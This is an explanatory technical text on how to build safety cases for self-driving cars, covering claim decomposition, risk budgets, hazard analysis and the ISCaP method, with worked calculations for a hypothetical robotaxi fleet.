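The ninth of the twelve acceptance criteria Waymo published in 2025, the High Severity Assessment, combines a list of scenarios with a discovery rate. It concerns scenarios with high injury potential. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo assesses how well it covers the reasonably foreseeable ones, how well it minimises the unknown ones, and how the ADS is predicted to perform across all scenarios of this kind. They give the rate at which new scenarios are discovered as an example of a measure for the unknown ones.

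This matches the two obligations fairly well, since it covers both how the car handles the listed scenarios and how much may be missing from the list. Counting only severe scenarios also avoids giving minor collisions, such as a scraped bumper, the same weight as ones that could kill a cyclist. But the assessment of unknown scenarios is qualitative, and the 2025 paper gives no targets, though it refers readers to other Waymo publications for how the company sets some of them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper what rate of discovery would stop a release. A falling rate could also mean either that few severe scenarios remain unknown or that the cars have been driving the same streets in the same weather.

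Waymo's managers can also cap the mileage of a new release, which limits exposure to hazards missing from the list. If each of Dunmere's 200 cars drove 150 km a day, the fleet would cover 30,000 km a day. At the estimated rate, it would meet an unseen type of hazard about seven times a day. With ten cars, it would meet one roughly every three days, and the engineers would have more time to learn from each before the next.

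## Ways of dividing the top claim so that nothing is left out

An argument can lose a hazard even when the hazard is on the list. Each time engineers replace a claim with sub-claims, some part of the original claim may end up under none of them. Two conditions prevent this. Suppose the parent claim is that some property holds for everything in a set K, and the sub-claims deal with the subsets K₁ to Kₙ. The subsets must jointly exhaust the set,

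K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ = K,

and the property must hold for the whole whenever it holds for each of the parts.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Dunmere could show that each of its 120 hazards causes at most 0.01 injury crashes per million kilometres and still exceed its limit of one, because 120 × 0.01 is 1.2. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for evidence both that the list is complete and that the claim distributes over its elements.

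### The exhaustiveness side-claim

The side-claim attached to a decomposition must state that both conditions hold, and it needs evidence like any other claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a software test. Three sub-claims support the claim that the testing was sound: the engineers can reliably tell a pass from a fail, they followed a sound procedure, and they tested the actual software. The conclusion follows only with a side-claim that nothing else could have spoiled the test. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the evidence for this side-claim to a hazard analysis.

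Bloomfield and Rushby want every such step to become deductive eventually, so that true sub-claims and a true side-claim guarantee the parent. Hawkins treats most safety arguments as inductive. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the premises in Assurance 2.0 are still only plausible, so the conclusion remains uncertain. But the step from the sub-claims to the parent now depends on a written side-claim that a reviewer can challenge, rather than on an unstated assumption. For unfinished cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software tools add a side-claim reading "something missing here", with no supporting evidence.

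*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits side-claims from its outline arguments for brevity, but warns that a real safety case would need them. A safety case that copies these outlines without adding the missing side-claims will have the same gaps.

Steps other than decomposition can also leave something out. Assurance 2.0 uses five kinds of step: decomposition, concretion (making a claim more precise), substitution (replacing a claim with an equivalent one), calculation and the incorporation of evidence. Dunmere used concretion to translate "no unreasonable risk" into a limit on injury crashes. That step left out the robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, and no way of dividing the injury limit will cover that case.

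### Overlapping sub-claims

The subsets can overlap without making the argument incomplete. For example, if a failing camera makes a car brake late for a cyclist, the hazard falls under both driving behaviour and hardware faults, so two claims address it.

Overlap causes trouble when engineers add up risks. Suppose the behaviour team estimates 0.6 injury crashes per million kilometres and the hardware team 0.5, and that 0.2 of each figure refers to the same crashes. The sum is 1.1, which is over Dunmere's limit, but the true total is

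0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9.

Double counting overstates the risk, which is cautious but could ground a fleet that meets its limit. Omitting the shared crashes is more dangerous. If each team leaves them to the other, the teams report 0.4 and 0.3, and the total of 0.7 is too low. A risk budget therefore works best when every crash belongs to exactly one class.

### Division by hazard

The traditional strategy is to argue that the developer has identified and controlled every hazard. Under ISO 26262, engineers combine each hazard with the operational situations in which it could cause an accident. They rate each combination, called a hazardous event, for severity of harm, exposure to the situation, and controllability, meaning the chance that the people involved can avoid the accident. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which reflects how much risk reduction is needed.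 Engineers then write safety goals to cover the hazardous events that have an ASIL.

For each risk, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) offers three options: accept it, change the definition of the product so that the event becomes rarer or milder, or add measures to mitigate it. Changing the definition usually has the most effect.

Dividing the top claim by hazard guarantees a recorded decision for every listed hazard. ISO 26262 also requires an argument that the safety goals are complete, meaning that a system that meets all of them is functionally safe. But that argument depends on the hazard list being complete, and Dunmere's list did not include a police officer.

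The strategy also makes it hard to check the total risk. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 26262 does not explicitly state the risk acceptance criteria behind its ASILs or the amount of risk reduction they require. An assessor therefore cannot add up the risk across 30 safety goals and compare the sum with a limit. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) points out that thousands of software elements, each a potential cause of failure, could in theory inherit ASIL A, the lowest level, from one safety goal, and the developer could still claim ASIL A for that goal.

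*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) makes the search for hazards more systematic by building hazardous scenarios from three parts: what the system is doing, the state of its environment, and the decision it takes. To find these scenarios, analysts compare the real state of the world with the system's estimate of it. In one example, an object may or may not be in a robot's path, the robot's estimate may or may not place it there, and the robot has four options, which gives 16 combinations to consider.

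This method could reveal the hazard at the dark junction, where the car mistakes the officer for an ordinary pedestrian. Like an ontology, though, it would do so only if the model of the environment already included traffic officers.

### The quantitative risk norm

Warg and colleagues propose dividing the top claim by what goes wrong on the road instead of by what might cause it. They give four reasons why the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 is poorly suited to automated driving.

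First, the number of situations is virtually infinite unless the ODD is very limited, so nobody can convincingly argue that a list of them is complete. Second, exposure depends on how the car drives. A cautious car meets fewer emergencies, so engineers cannot treat their frequency as known in advance. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes the same criticism of an earlier study, which estimated exposure from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route.

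Third, a hazard is hard to define without knowing how the car will respond to it. A fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt can be a hazard in a car with a human driver, who expects stronger braking, but an ADS informed of the limit can slow down and leave a longer gap. Finally, hazard analysis assigns a single frequency to a condition such as snow or pedestrians crossing, but the real frequency varies with time and place.

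The quantitative risk norm replaces this analysis with a risk budget. Developers first divide harm into consequence classes and set a maximum frequency for each. In their example, Warg and colleagues use three classes of injury and three of lesser consequences, such as bodywork damage or a frightened pedestrian. They don't specify the limits, because deciding how safe is safe enough is partly a political question.

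Developers then sort all possible incidents into types. Each type may contribute to several consequence classes. If f(j, k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class, the norm requires

Σₖ f(j, k) < F(j) for every class j.

Each incident type produces one safety goal, which is to keep incidents of that type below their allotted frequency. One invented example is a collision with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user at less than 10 km/h. In this example, 70% of the collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Halving the frequency allowed for this type would halve its contribution to both injury classes, but it would also make the car harder to build.

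The argument for completeness has three steps and does not need a list of situations. First, the norm defines what "sufficiently safe" means. Second, every theoretically possible incident belongs to one of the types. Third, if incidents of each type occur less often than the frequency set for that type, and these frequencies satisfy the inequality, then the whole system meets the norm.

| | Hazard analysis in ISO 26262 | Quantitative risk norm |
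|---|---|---|
| Engineers list | Malfunctions combined with situations | Types of incident |
| A safety goal requires them to | Prevent or control a hazard, at some ASIL | Keep an incident type below a stated frequency |
| Exposure is | An input to the analysis | Partly a result of how the car drives |
| The goals are complete because | Analysts found all the relevant hazardous events | Every possible incident has a type by definition |
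| Scenarios help to | Set the goals | Design a car that meets the goals |

The definition must still be written carefully to avoid gaps. The example has three types of incident with vulnerable road users: a near miss, a collision below 10 km/h, and one between 10 and 70 km/h. A collision at 75 km/h fits none of them, so a car that could go that fast would need a fourth type. Warg and colleagues propose to define most types by the kind of object involved and the impact speed, or by distance and speed for near misses. They find it harder to define induced incidents, in which the automated car causes an incident between other road users without being hit itself. They also assume for now that they can count a pile-up as several two-party incidents.

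Developers must be able to show how much each type contributes to every consequence class, and the types must be useful to designers. Separating collisions with haemophiliacs from other pedestrian collisions would not help designers, because no camera can tell a haemophiliac from another pedestrian. There is also an ethical constraint, since a low total of deaths would hardly be acceptable if the budget allotted all of them to children on the grounds that children are harder to avoid.

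The method makes the list of goals complete, but it doesn't make the goals easier to meet. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity remains in the design work, where engineers need to analyse scenarios and failures.

In a later version of the argument, *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) divides the top claim into two main goals: the ADS statistically fulfils the norm, and the norm exhaustively enumerates the loss events (accidents and near-accidents) of the ODD. The second goal is in effect an exhaustiveness side-claim, and the paper supports it with a generic category for all "other" loss events. The completeness problem returns further down the argument, where the estimates of how often losses will occur assume that the developer has properly considered all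 statistically relevant adverse events. An unknown hazard could falsify that assumption and make the estimated frequencies too low, but it would not falsify the second goal, because its consequences would still belong to some category.

### A risk budget for Dunmere

Dunmere's engineers divide their limit of 1.0 injury crash per million kilometres among three named types of crash and a remainder. They assign each crash to the first row of the table that fits, so a crash that injures both a cyclist and another driver counts once, in the first row.

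| Incident type | Budget, injury crashes per million km |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.2 |
| Collision with another motor vehicle | 0.5 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.1 |
| Every other injury crash | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 |

The last row could include hitting a horse, rolling down an embankment, or making another driver swerve into a tree. It also includes crashes that nobody at Dunmere has imagined. If A is the set of all injury crashes and N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the named types, the remainder is

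R = A \ (N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ N₃),

that is, everything in A that is in none of the other three. The four classes therefore exhaust A whatever happens on the road. Average rates add up whether or not the types of crash are independent, so if each class stays below its budget, the total stays below 1.0. Both parts of the side-claim are true by logic and arithmetic alone.

The guarantee covers only the set that Dunmere divided. A passenger who breaks a finger in a closing door has not been in a crash, so the injury is outside A and no row includes it.

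The claim about the remainder is much harder to support than the claims about the named types. Engineers can simulate thousands of pedestrians stepping off kerbs, but they cannot sample "every other injury crash". Success with the examples they think of, such as the horse, is little evidence about the rest. The remainder also meets neither of Warg and colleagues' requirements for an incident type, because its contribution to each consequence class is unknown and it gives designers nothing definite to design for.

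Suppose Dunmere added a second limit of 0.02 fatal crashes per million kilometres. If 5% of injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are fatal, 1% of those with vehicles and 2% of those with fixed objects, the named types account for 0.010 + 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.017. That leaves 0.003 for the remainder, so at most 1.5% of its 0.2 injury crashes could be fatal. Nobody can estimate the actual percentage, because the remainder consists of crashes that have not been described.

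The most direct evidence about the remainder is driving experience. By the formula for field testing, showing with 95% confidence that remainder crashes occur at a rate below 0.2 per million kilometres takes about 15 million kilometres without one. Dunmere's 200 cars would need 500 days to drive that far. One remainder crash during that time would raise the required distance to about 23.7 million kilometres, or 790 days of driving.

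Showing that the fleet meets the overall limit takes far less driving. The imagined record of 10 million kilometres with three injury crashes was enough. But even if all three were collisions with other vehicles, the 95% upper bound on the rate of remainder crashes would be 0.3 per million kilometres, above the budget of 0.2. The fleet's record could therefore support the top claim as a separate leg (line of argument) while the argument from the budget remained unfinished.

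Dunmere could shrink the remainder by naming more types, but a smaller budget takes more driving to verify. If collisions with animals got their own row and half of the remainder's budget, the remainder would keep 0.1, and Dunmere would need 30 million kilometres without a remainder crash. It could instead raise the remainder's budget to 0.4 by taking 0.2 from collisions with vehicles. That would cut the distance from the current 15 million kilometres to 7.5 million, but the cars would have to be better at avoiding other vehicles.

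Some unknown hazards fall outside the remainder, so the claims about the named types also depend on causes that nobody has listed. For example, if a car misreads the police officer and pulls out into the cross traffic, the resulting collision with another motor vehicle counts against the budget of 0.5. For the named types, engineers at least know what the car must not hit, and they can test its ability to avoid a van without knowing every reason a van might be there.

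### Division by ODD condition or scenario

Another strategy is to divide the claim by driving condition. This ensures that every listed condition has a claim, and it can prevent a good average from hiding poor performance at night or in the rain. If wᵢ is the share of kilometres driven in condition i and rᵢ is the crash rate there, the overall rate is Σ wᵢrᵢ, provided that every kilometre belongs to exactly one condition.

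| Condition | Share of kilometres | Injury crashes per million km | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Dry, night | 25% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Rain, day | 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Rain, night | 5% | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.86 |

On these invented figures, Dunmere meets its limit. In a wet November, rainy nights might rise to 15% of the driving while dry days fall to 50%. The total would then be 1.10, even though the cars performed the same as before in each condition. Dunmere would have to make a claim about the mix of conditions as well as about each condition.

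The table also has no row for fog. Foggy kilometres count as dry, so bad driving in fog only slightly worsens the average for dry weather. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of an office robot. If its makers list "walls" and "doors" without specifying their materials, they may overlook translucent ones, which some sensors cannot detect. More detail would expose such gaps but would also create more combinations to analyse.

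Developers can combine this strategy with a risk norm. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022), the argument has five risk norms for different types and severities of accident, and divides each by seven levels of exposure to pedestrians on different types of road. Each of the 35 combinations has its own maximum probability of a collision per encounter. If someone walks or cycles into the path of a Dunmere car once every 10 km, there are 100,000 encounters per million kilometres. The budget of 0.2 then allows a collision in two encounters per million. On streets where this happens every kilometre, keeping to the same budget requires a probability ten times lower. (Engineers can divide such a probability further, by type of perception error.)

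Some divisions by circumstance are logically exhaustive, like Dunmere's remainder. York's SACE guidance first separates operation inside the defined operating context from operation outside it. For operation outside it, developers must show that the system recognises the boundary, handles the transitions and keeps risk low until it is back inside or has stopped. Loba and colleagues similarly divide scenarios into known and unknown ones. In both cases the second category resembles "everything else", and developers must support it with evidence of how the car responds to surprises in general.

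### Division by kind of argument

Loba and colleagues also divide the whole argument by the kind of reason given. They derived ten structural requirements from published work and the concerns of people who write and assess safety arguments, then built a structure to meet those requirements.

- The product argument is that the vehicle itself meets its risk acceptance criteria.
- The process argument is that the organisation is capable of developing such a vehicle. Beneath it are a conformity argument about voluntary standards and a compliance argument about the law.
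- The context argument explains the system, its ODD and the terms used, so that outsiders can follow the rest.
- The soundness argument covers the methods used to deal with uncertainty in the argument itself, such as independent reviews.

This division makes a developer less likely to forget a whole kind of support. Without it, a firm with excellent test results might say nothing about its safety culture. But the branches do not divide the risk. All of Dunmere's 120 hazards would still belong in the product argument, and an excellent process argument would not supply the missing claim about hand signals. The soundness argument would be a natural place for evidence that nothing has been left out, though someone would still have to produce that evidence.

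The conformity branch also has a completeness problem. Loba and colleagues note that automated driving has no agreed set of standards and that new standards appear frequently. A developer therefore has to justify its choice of standards before it can claim to follow the relevant ones. They leave the question of how to budget risk within the argument to future research.

### Division by life-cycle stage

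*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of making and running the car. It comes from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company whose driving system uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. The method builds on Assurance 2.0 and has three levels.

The first level has three phases: requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. The second level divides these into five, six and four stages respectively, such as test planning and incident handling. The stages come mostly from international standards. The third level divides each stage using the 5M1E categories from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. "Material" here means things like datasets and requirements, and "environment" includes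 company policies. Measurement applies to each of the other five categories, so every stage has ten subcases, and the 15 stages have at least 150 in total.

With so many slots, a developer is unlikely to leave out who designed the tests or which tools they used. In the case study on Wayve's system, the evidence that suitable people ran the tests is their CVs, plus reports that check their qualifications and experience.

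Chen and colleagues handle hazards separately, before dividing the top claim. They replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a side-claim that the requirements are complete and correct. If Dunmere had no requirement about hand signals, it could fill in all 150 subcases and its cars would still drive past the officer. The method thoroughly checks how the developer handled its requirements, but the completeness of the safety argument depends on the side-claim.

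The division by phase is also uneven, because Chen and colleagues include component development in requirements engineering rather than giving it a phase of its own. In a system that learns to drive from data, component development includes the training, which largely determines how the car behaves. They cover the training data under "material", but a developer might well want a separate claim about the training itself.

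### Published templates

A developer can also start from an existing decomposition. Wagner and Carlan published the top nine levels of the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, which they developed at the consultancy Edge Case Research. Of its three pillars, "Live It Right" covers the organisation's safety culture and management, "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers what happens on the road.

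The second pillar uses several of the strategies above. Engineers start from the losses that could occur, identify the hazards that could lead to them, and draw a quantitative fault tree for each hazard. The tree shows how combinations of causes produce the hazard, and each node can have its own share of a risk budget. The third pillar includes a claim that these trees correctly describe how often the causes occur in practice. If a cause occurs on the road more often than the tree predicts, or is missing from the tree, the developer has found a fault in the argument and can correct it.

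Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks and cars, divides its top claim into five principles: its vehicles must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company must be trustworthy. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes the framework as a superset of the claims Aurora considers necessary, from which the company selects those that apply to each use. When it removes the human operator from the vehicle, it "tailors out" the claims about hiring and training operators and "tailors in" others, such as the vehicle's ability to reach a safe state after a fault.

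When developers start from a superset of claims and remove those that don't apply, each omission is a deliberate choice that someone can review. But this process cannot add a claim that the superset lacks. Aurora found such a gap in UL 4600, which deliberately excludes road tests of prototypes with human operators, and wrote the missing claims itself.

Comparing templates can expose gaps if the comparison goes below the headings. Wagner and Carlan map all five of Aurora's principles onto their own three pillars, and they assign resilience to the engineering pillar. According to Beuse and Lieu, most of Aurora's cybersecurity claims come under resilience, but Wagner and Carlan's framework does not yet cover security. Those claims therefore have no counterpart in the framework, even though the headings match.

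York's SACE has a similar mismatch between its top claim and its contents. It claims that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but its eight stages for building the argument, from defining the operating context to verification, cover only activities before deployment. A developer that completed every SACE pattern would still have to write the part of the argument about managing safety in operation. SACE also leaves out the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

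## A worked decomposition from perception errors to crash probability

Most published safety case templates stop well above the level at which engineers test a neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, for example, has a sample claim about a whole vehicle (at most 89 crashes per million miles on average) and another about one component (an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them), but it doesn't connect the two. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) pointed out this gap and proposed an early method of closing it, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). ISCaP is a template for the part of a safety case that links a vehicle's crash risk to the error rates of one perception component.

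### From a wrong frame to a crash

A perception task assigns the correct output to every input. For a camera image, the correct output might be a set of boxes around the vehicles. A frame is one input together with its output. A misperception is a frame in which the component's output differs from the correct one.

Most misperceptions are harmless, because a car that fails to detect a distant van for a tenth of a second can still brake in time. ISCaP therefore deals with sequences of frames. A misperception pattern is a set of drives that contain specified misperceptions, such as all drives in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames.

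Suppose an automated car is waiting to make an unprotected left turn, with no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. If it turns when an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop, the two collide. A traffic situation in which some behaviour of the automated car would cause a crash is called a hazardous-behaviour-sensitive scenario. The scenario includes the reactions of other road users, and its definition does not specify why the car might behave that way.

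The car may behave hazardously because its detector misses the oncoming vehicle for several frames, or misplaces it so that the car misjudges its speed. A hazardous misperception pattern combines the scenario with all the sequences of misperceptions that would cause the hazardous behaviour in that scenario. Engineers identify these sequences by analysis and experiment. The same misses would not fit the pattern if the car were parked, because the scenario would be absent.

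### The bound at each level

Every claim in ISCaP is an upper bound on a probability. The top bound, B, limits the probability that, in a randomly chosen frame of driving, the car crashes because of the component's misperceptions.

The first step splits B by hazardous pattern:

B = R + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ.

Each Bᵢ is an upper limit on the crashes due to one pattern, and R is the limit for crashes that fit no listed pattern. To avoid double counting, engineers treat any overlap between two patterns as a separate pattern.

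Next, the chain rule of probability splits each Bᵢ into three factors:

Bᵢ = s × m × c.

The scenario rate s is the probability that a frame ends a drive of the relevant kind, such as a left turn across traffic. The pattern rate m is the probability that the dangerous misperceptions occur in such a drive. The crash rate c is the probability of a crash given both. A separate claim must establish that misperceptions outside the pattern cannot cause a crash in this scenario.

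Because of this separation, developers who retrain a detector need to revise only the pattern rate, since the scenario rate depends on the roads and hardly at all on the detector. The location of errors also matters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modeled road hazards and found that perception failures at high speed reduced safety more on open stretches than at intersections, while at low speed the opposite was true.

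The third step splits the pattern rate by perception condition. These conditions, such as poor light or an oddly shaped vehicle, affect how well the component perceives but not how the car drives:

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ.

Here wⱼ is the share of scenarios with condition j, and mⱼ is the pattern rate in that condition. Every scenario outside the special conditions counts as "nominal", so the list of conditions is exhaustive by definition.

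Finally, a linking expression F converts the single-frame error rate pⱼ into the rate of the whole pattern, mⱼ = F(pⱼ). Engineers can measure pⱼ by running the component on labelled test frames and counting only the errors that contribute to the pattern. They then add a margin for sampling error. F may differ between conditions. For example, raindrops might disturb each frame independently, but a car that reflects little laser light is hard to detect in every frame.

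### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, in which the automated car approaches a stopped car and fails to brake in time because it has not detected the stopped car. The perception component was PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar scans. They tested it on KITTI, a public dataset recorded in the Karlsruhe area in clear summer daylight. The automated car had a top speed of 40 km/h and processed ten frames a second.

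From physics and simulation they found that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames, if it begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. The automated car also has a tracker, which remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 5 + 9 = 14 misses. Since the approach lasts at most 55 frames, they defined the pattern as 14 or more misses in 55 frames, in any order. If misses are independent, the linking expression is a binomial sum:

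F(p) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55.

They used one special condition, crowded scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate, 99% confidence | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound on pattern rate | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
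| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to overall pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to m = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. For the scenario rate, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The automated car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so s = 1.11/500, or about 0.0022. They set c to 1, although some sequences of 14 misses are harmless. The bound for this pattern is then

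0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

A frame covers only about a metre of road, and the car meets two million stopped cars per million kilometres, so the bound allows about 200 crashes over that distance. Dunmere's budget for collisions with other motor vehicles is 0.5 injury crashes over the same distance. The figure of 200 is an upper limit based on several pessimistic assumptions, and many of those crashes would injure nobody, but it is still far too high to support Dunmere's top claim.

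Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound, even though the detector missed slightly fewer frames in them than in ordinary scenes. Their bound is higher only because the test set had so few crowded frames. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the result would fall to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A developer could therefore decide to collect more crowded scenes before retraining the detector.

The margin for crowded scenes is also too small. The detector missed three of the 67 frames, and the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues used is inaccurate for such small counts. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level has an upper limit of about 0.154 instead of 0.110. That change alone would make the final bound about 16 times higher.

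### Why the inner steps are deductive

ISCaP's inner steps are meant to be deductive, like those of Assurance 2.0. Engineers reason inductively only in the evidence, where they generalise from test frames to future driving. Salay and colleagues took this design from Rushby (2015), *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*.

In a shorter paper, *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), John Rushby favors deductive steps because safety cases are too large for anyone to grasp whole, and reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time. If a step is inductive, reviewers must either believe that its gap is insignificant, in which case the author could have called the step deductive, or rely on another part of the argument to fill the gap.

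His other reason is that nobody can estimate the size of the gap in an inductive step. Adding the missing premise would make the step deductive. An author who knew anything about that premise should have added it. Otherwise, the author cannot say how much doubt it causes.

Rushby still allows for doubt about evidence. He suggests measuring how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and accepting the claim once this measure passes a threshold. In an example with invented probabilities, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. If engineers first check that the specification is testable, the figure falls to 13%.

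An obvious objection is that strictly deductive steps are hard to write. Rushby replies that assurance is hard, so any ease gained through inductive steps would be illusory. Authors can also choose intermediate claims that make the argument manageable, as mathematicians do with lemmas. But he suspects that the approach suits claims about software correctness better than claims about whole-system safety. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) later treats logical soundness as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside probabilistic assessment, dialectical examination and residual risks.

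The stopped-car case does not fully meet Rushby's standard. The binomial formula is valid only if misses in successive frames are independent, and the case study includes no evidence that they are. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

Suppose the detector misses the same 1% of stopped cars in every frame. The measured miss rate could still be 5.2%, with one percentage point due to these cars and the rest to scattered misses. But the pattern rate would be at least 0.01, about 100 times the calculated bound. More test frames of the same kind would not remove this doubt about an inner step if engineers recorded only the average miss rate.

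### Proving that a breakdown is correct

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* goes further than ISCaP by having a computer check an inner step. It divides the ADS into three components: SENSE perceives the surroundings, PLAN decides what to do, and ACT controls the brakes and other actuators. Engineers write a formal model of each component and one of the ODD, and software then tries to prove that the models together guarantee the safety requirement.

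In the paper's example the requirement is that the car never hits a pedestrian. The models are simple:

- PLAN requests maximum braking whenever the situation is not safe, for instance when the car might otherwise become unable to stop before reaching a pedestrian.
- SENSE estimates the position of any pedestrian within range to within a fixed error, and never places a pedestrian who is ahead of the car behind it.
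- ACT produces the requested acceleration to within a fixed error.
- In the ODD, pedestrians cross no faster than a stated speed.

A proof covers every combination and timing of events that the models allow, which no test programme could do. It also closes a gap that can easily arise when different teams write the requirements for different components.

Real components sometimes violate their models, so the method then accounts for the probability of violations. Suppose the risk norm allows a low-speed impact in at most 1% of encounters with pedestrians on a given type of road. Without violations there would be no impacts, so the norm is met if the allowed violation rates of SENSE, PLAN and ACT add up to at most 0.01. Unlike ISCaP's binomial formula, this sum is a valid upper limit on the impact rate even if the violations are correlated.

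However, this makes the requirement on perception much stricter. ISCaP tolerates 13 missed frames, but here a single violation uses up part of the budget. A detector that missed 5.2% of frames independently would miss at least one in about 95% of 55-frame approaches. SENSE would therefore have to include a tracker that bridges short gaps, or the model would have to allow for them.

A proof also doesn't show that the models match reality. The paper assumes the ODD model is correct without giving evidence, and the 0.01 doesn't account for the chance that it is wrong. A cyclist who crosses faster than the stated speed could be hit even if all three components meet their specifications. The pedestrian example is also only a sketch, which assumes that a proof exists in order to show where it would fit in a safety case.

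### Where a crash could be missing

In ISCaP, completeness depends mainly on R, the bound on crashes that fit no listed pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest basing R on a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States, which leaves 0.6%. They note that this assumes crash data from human drivers apply to automated cars. Because the 0.6% is a share of crashes, a developer would need an overall crash rate to convert it into a probability per frame. The case study does not give R a value, so the 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ bounds only one kind of crash and the top bound remains unknown.

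Each scenario also has its own version of the exhaustiveness side-claim, which is that misperceptions outside the pattern cannot cause a crash. The case study supports this claim by considering only missed detections and assuming that the automated car perceives everything else about a detected car correctly. Without that assumption, a crash could happen with no missed detections, for example if the detector registered the stopped car but placed it in the next lane.

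ISCaP also assumes that all other components work as designed, so other parts of the safety case must cover failed sensors, faulty brakes and errors in the tracker or the planning software. Combinations of perception errors and faults in other components are easier to overlook. If slightly weak brakes reduced the number of misses needed for a crash from 14 to 12, the bound would be about nine times higher. The brake team might consider the weakness tolerable, and the perception team would have no reason to know about it. Salay and colleagues allow developers to replace the assumption with a stated failure rate, for example for a camera, if they include that rate in the calculation.

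ISCaP would not cover the hazard of Dunmere's police officer at the dark junction. The detector in the case study sorts objects into cars, pedestrians and cyclists. If it labels the officer a pedestrian, its output is correct, so there is no misperception, and the resulting crash does not count even towards R. The other components could also be working as designed. Dunmere would need to define a separate perception task, such as recognising who is directing traffic, or cover the hazard elsewhere in its safety case.

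### When one number is wrong

The robustness test assumes one input to the stopped-car calculation is too low by a factor of ten. The error is slightly smaller for crowded scenes because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. The test excludes R.

| Input that is wrong | Used | True | Corrected bound per frame | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario rate | 0.0022 | 0.022 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 times |
| Share of crowded scenes | 0.043 | 0.43 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 times |
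| Miss rate, crowded scenes | 0.110 | 1 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 430 times |
| Miss rate, ordinary scenes | 0.067 | 0.67 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 9,800 times |

The result is proportional to the scenario rate, so an error in that rate causes the same percentage error in the result. The miss rate has a far larger effect because a crash requires many misses in one approach. At a miss rate of 0.67, the detector would almost certainly miss at least 14 of the 55 frames in each approach.

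Engineers would surely notice a detector that missed two thirds of its frames. They could more easily overlook a doubling of the miss rate, from 0.067 to 0.134, if the test data came from the wrong season or city. The doubling would multiply the pattern rate in ordinary scenes by about 1,000 and the final bound by about 120. A miss rate ten times lower, 0.0067, would give a pattern rate of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is not credible. At that level, the few cars that the detector never detects would determine the risk.

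ISCaP makes this sensitivity easy to calculate. But all its numbers feed into one result, so if a miss rate proves wrong, no separate argument supports the bound.

There are good reasons to doubt the miss rates. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, also tested PointPillars networks on KITTI, and on nuScenes. They set thresholds for rejecting uncertain detections, with a target that limited false or misplaced detections. When they treated frames as independent, some thresholds set on near objects or in clear weather failed the target on far objects or in rain. ISCaP's case study, however, concerns misses.

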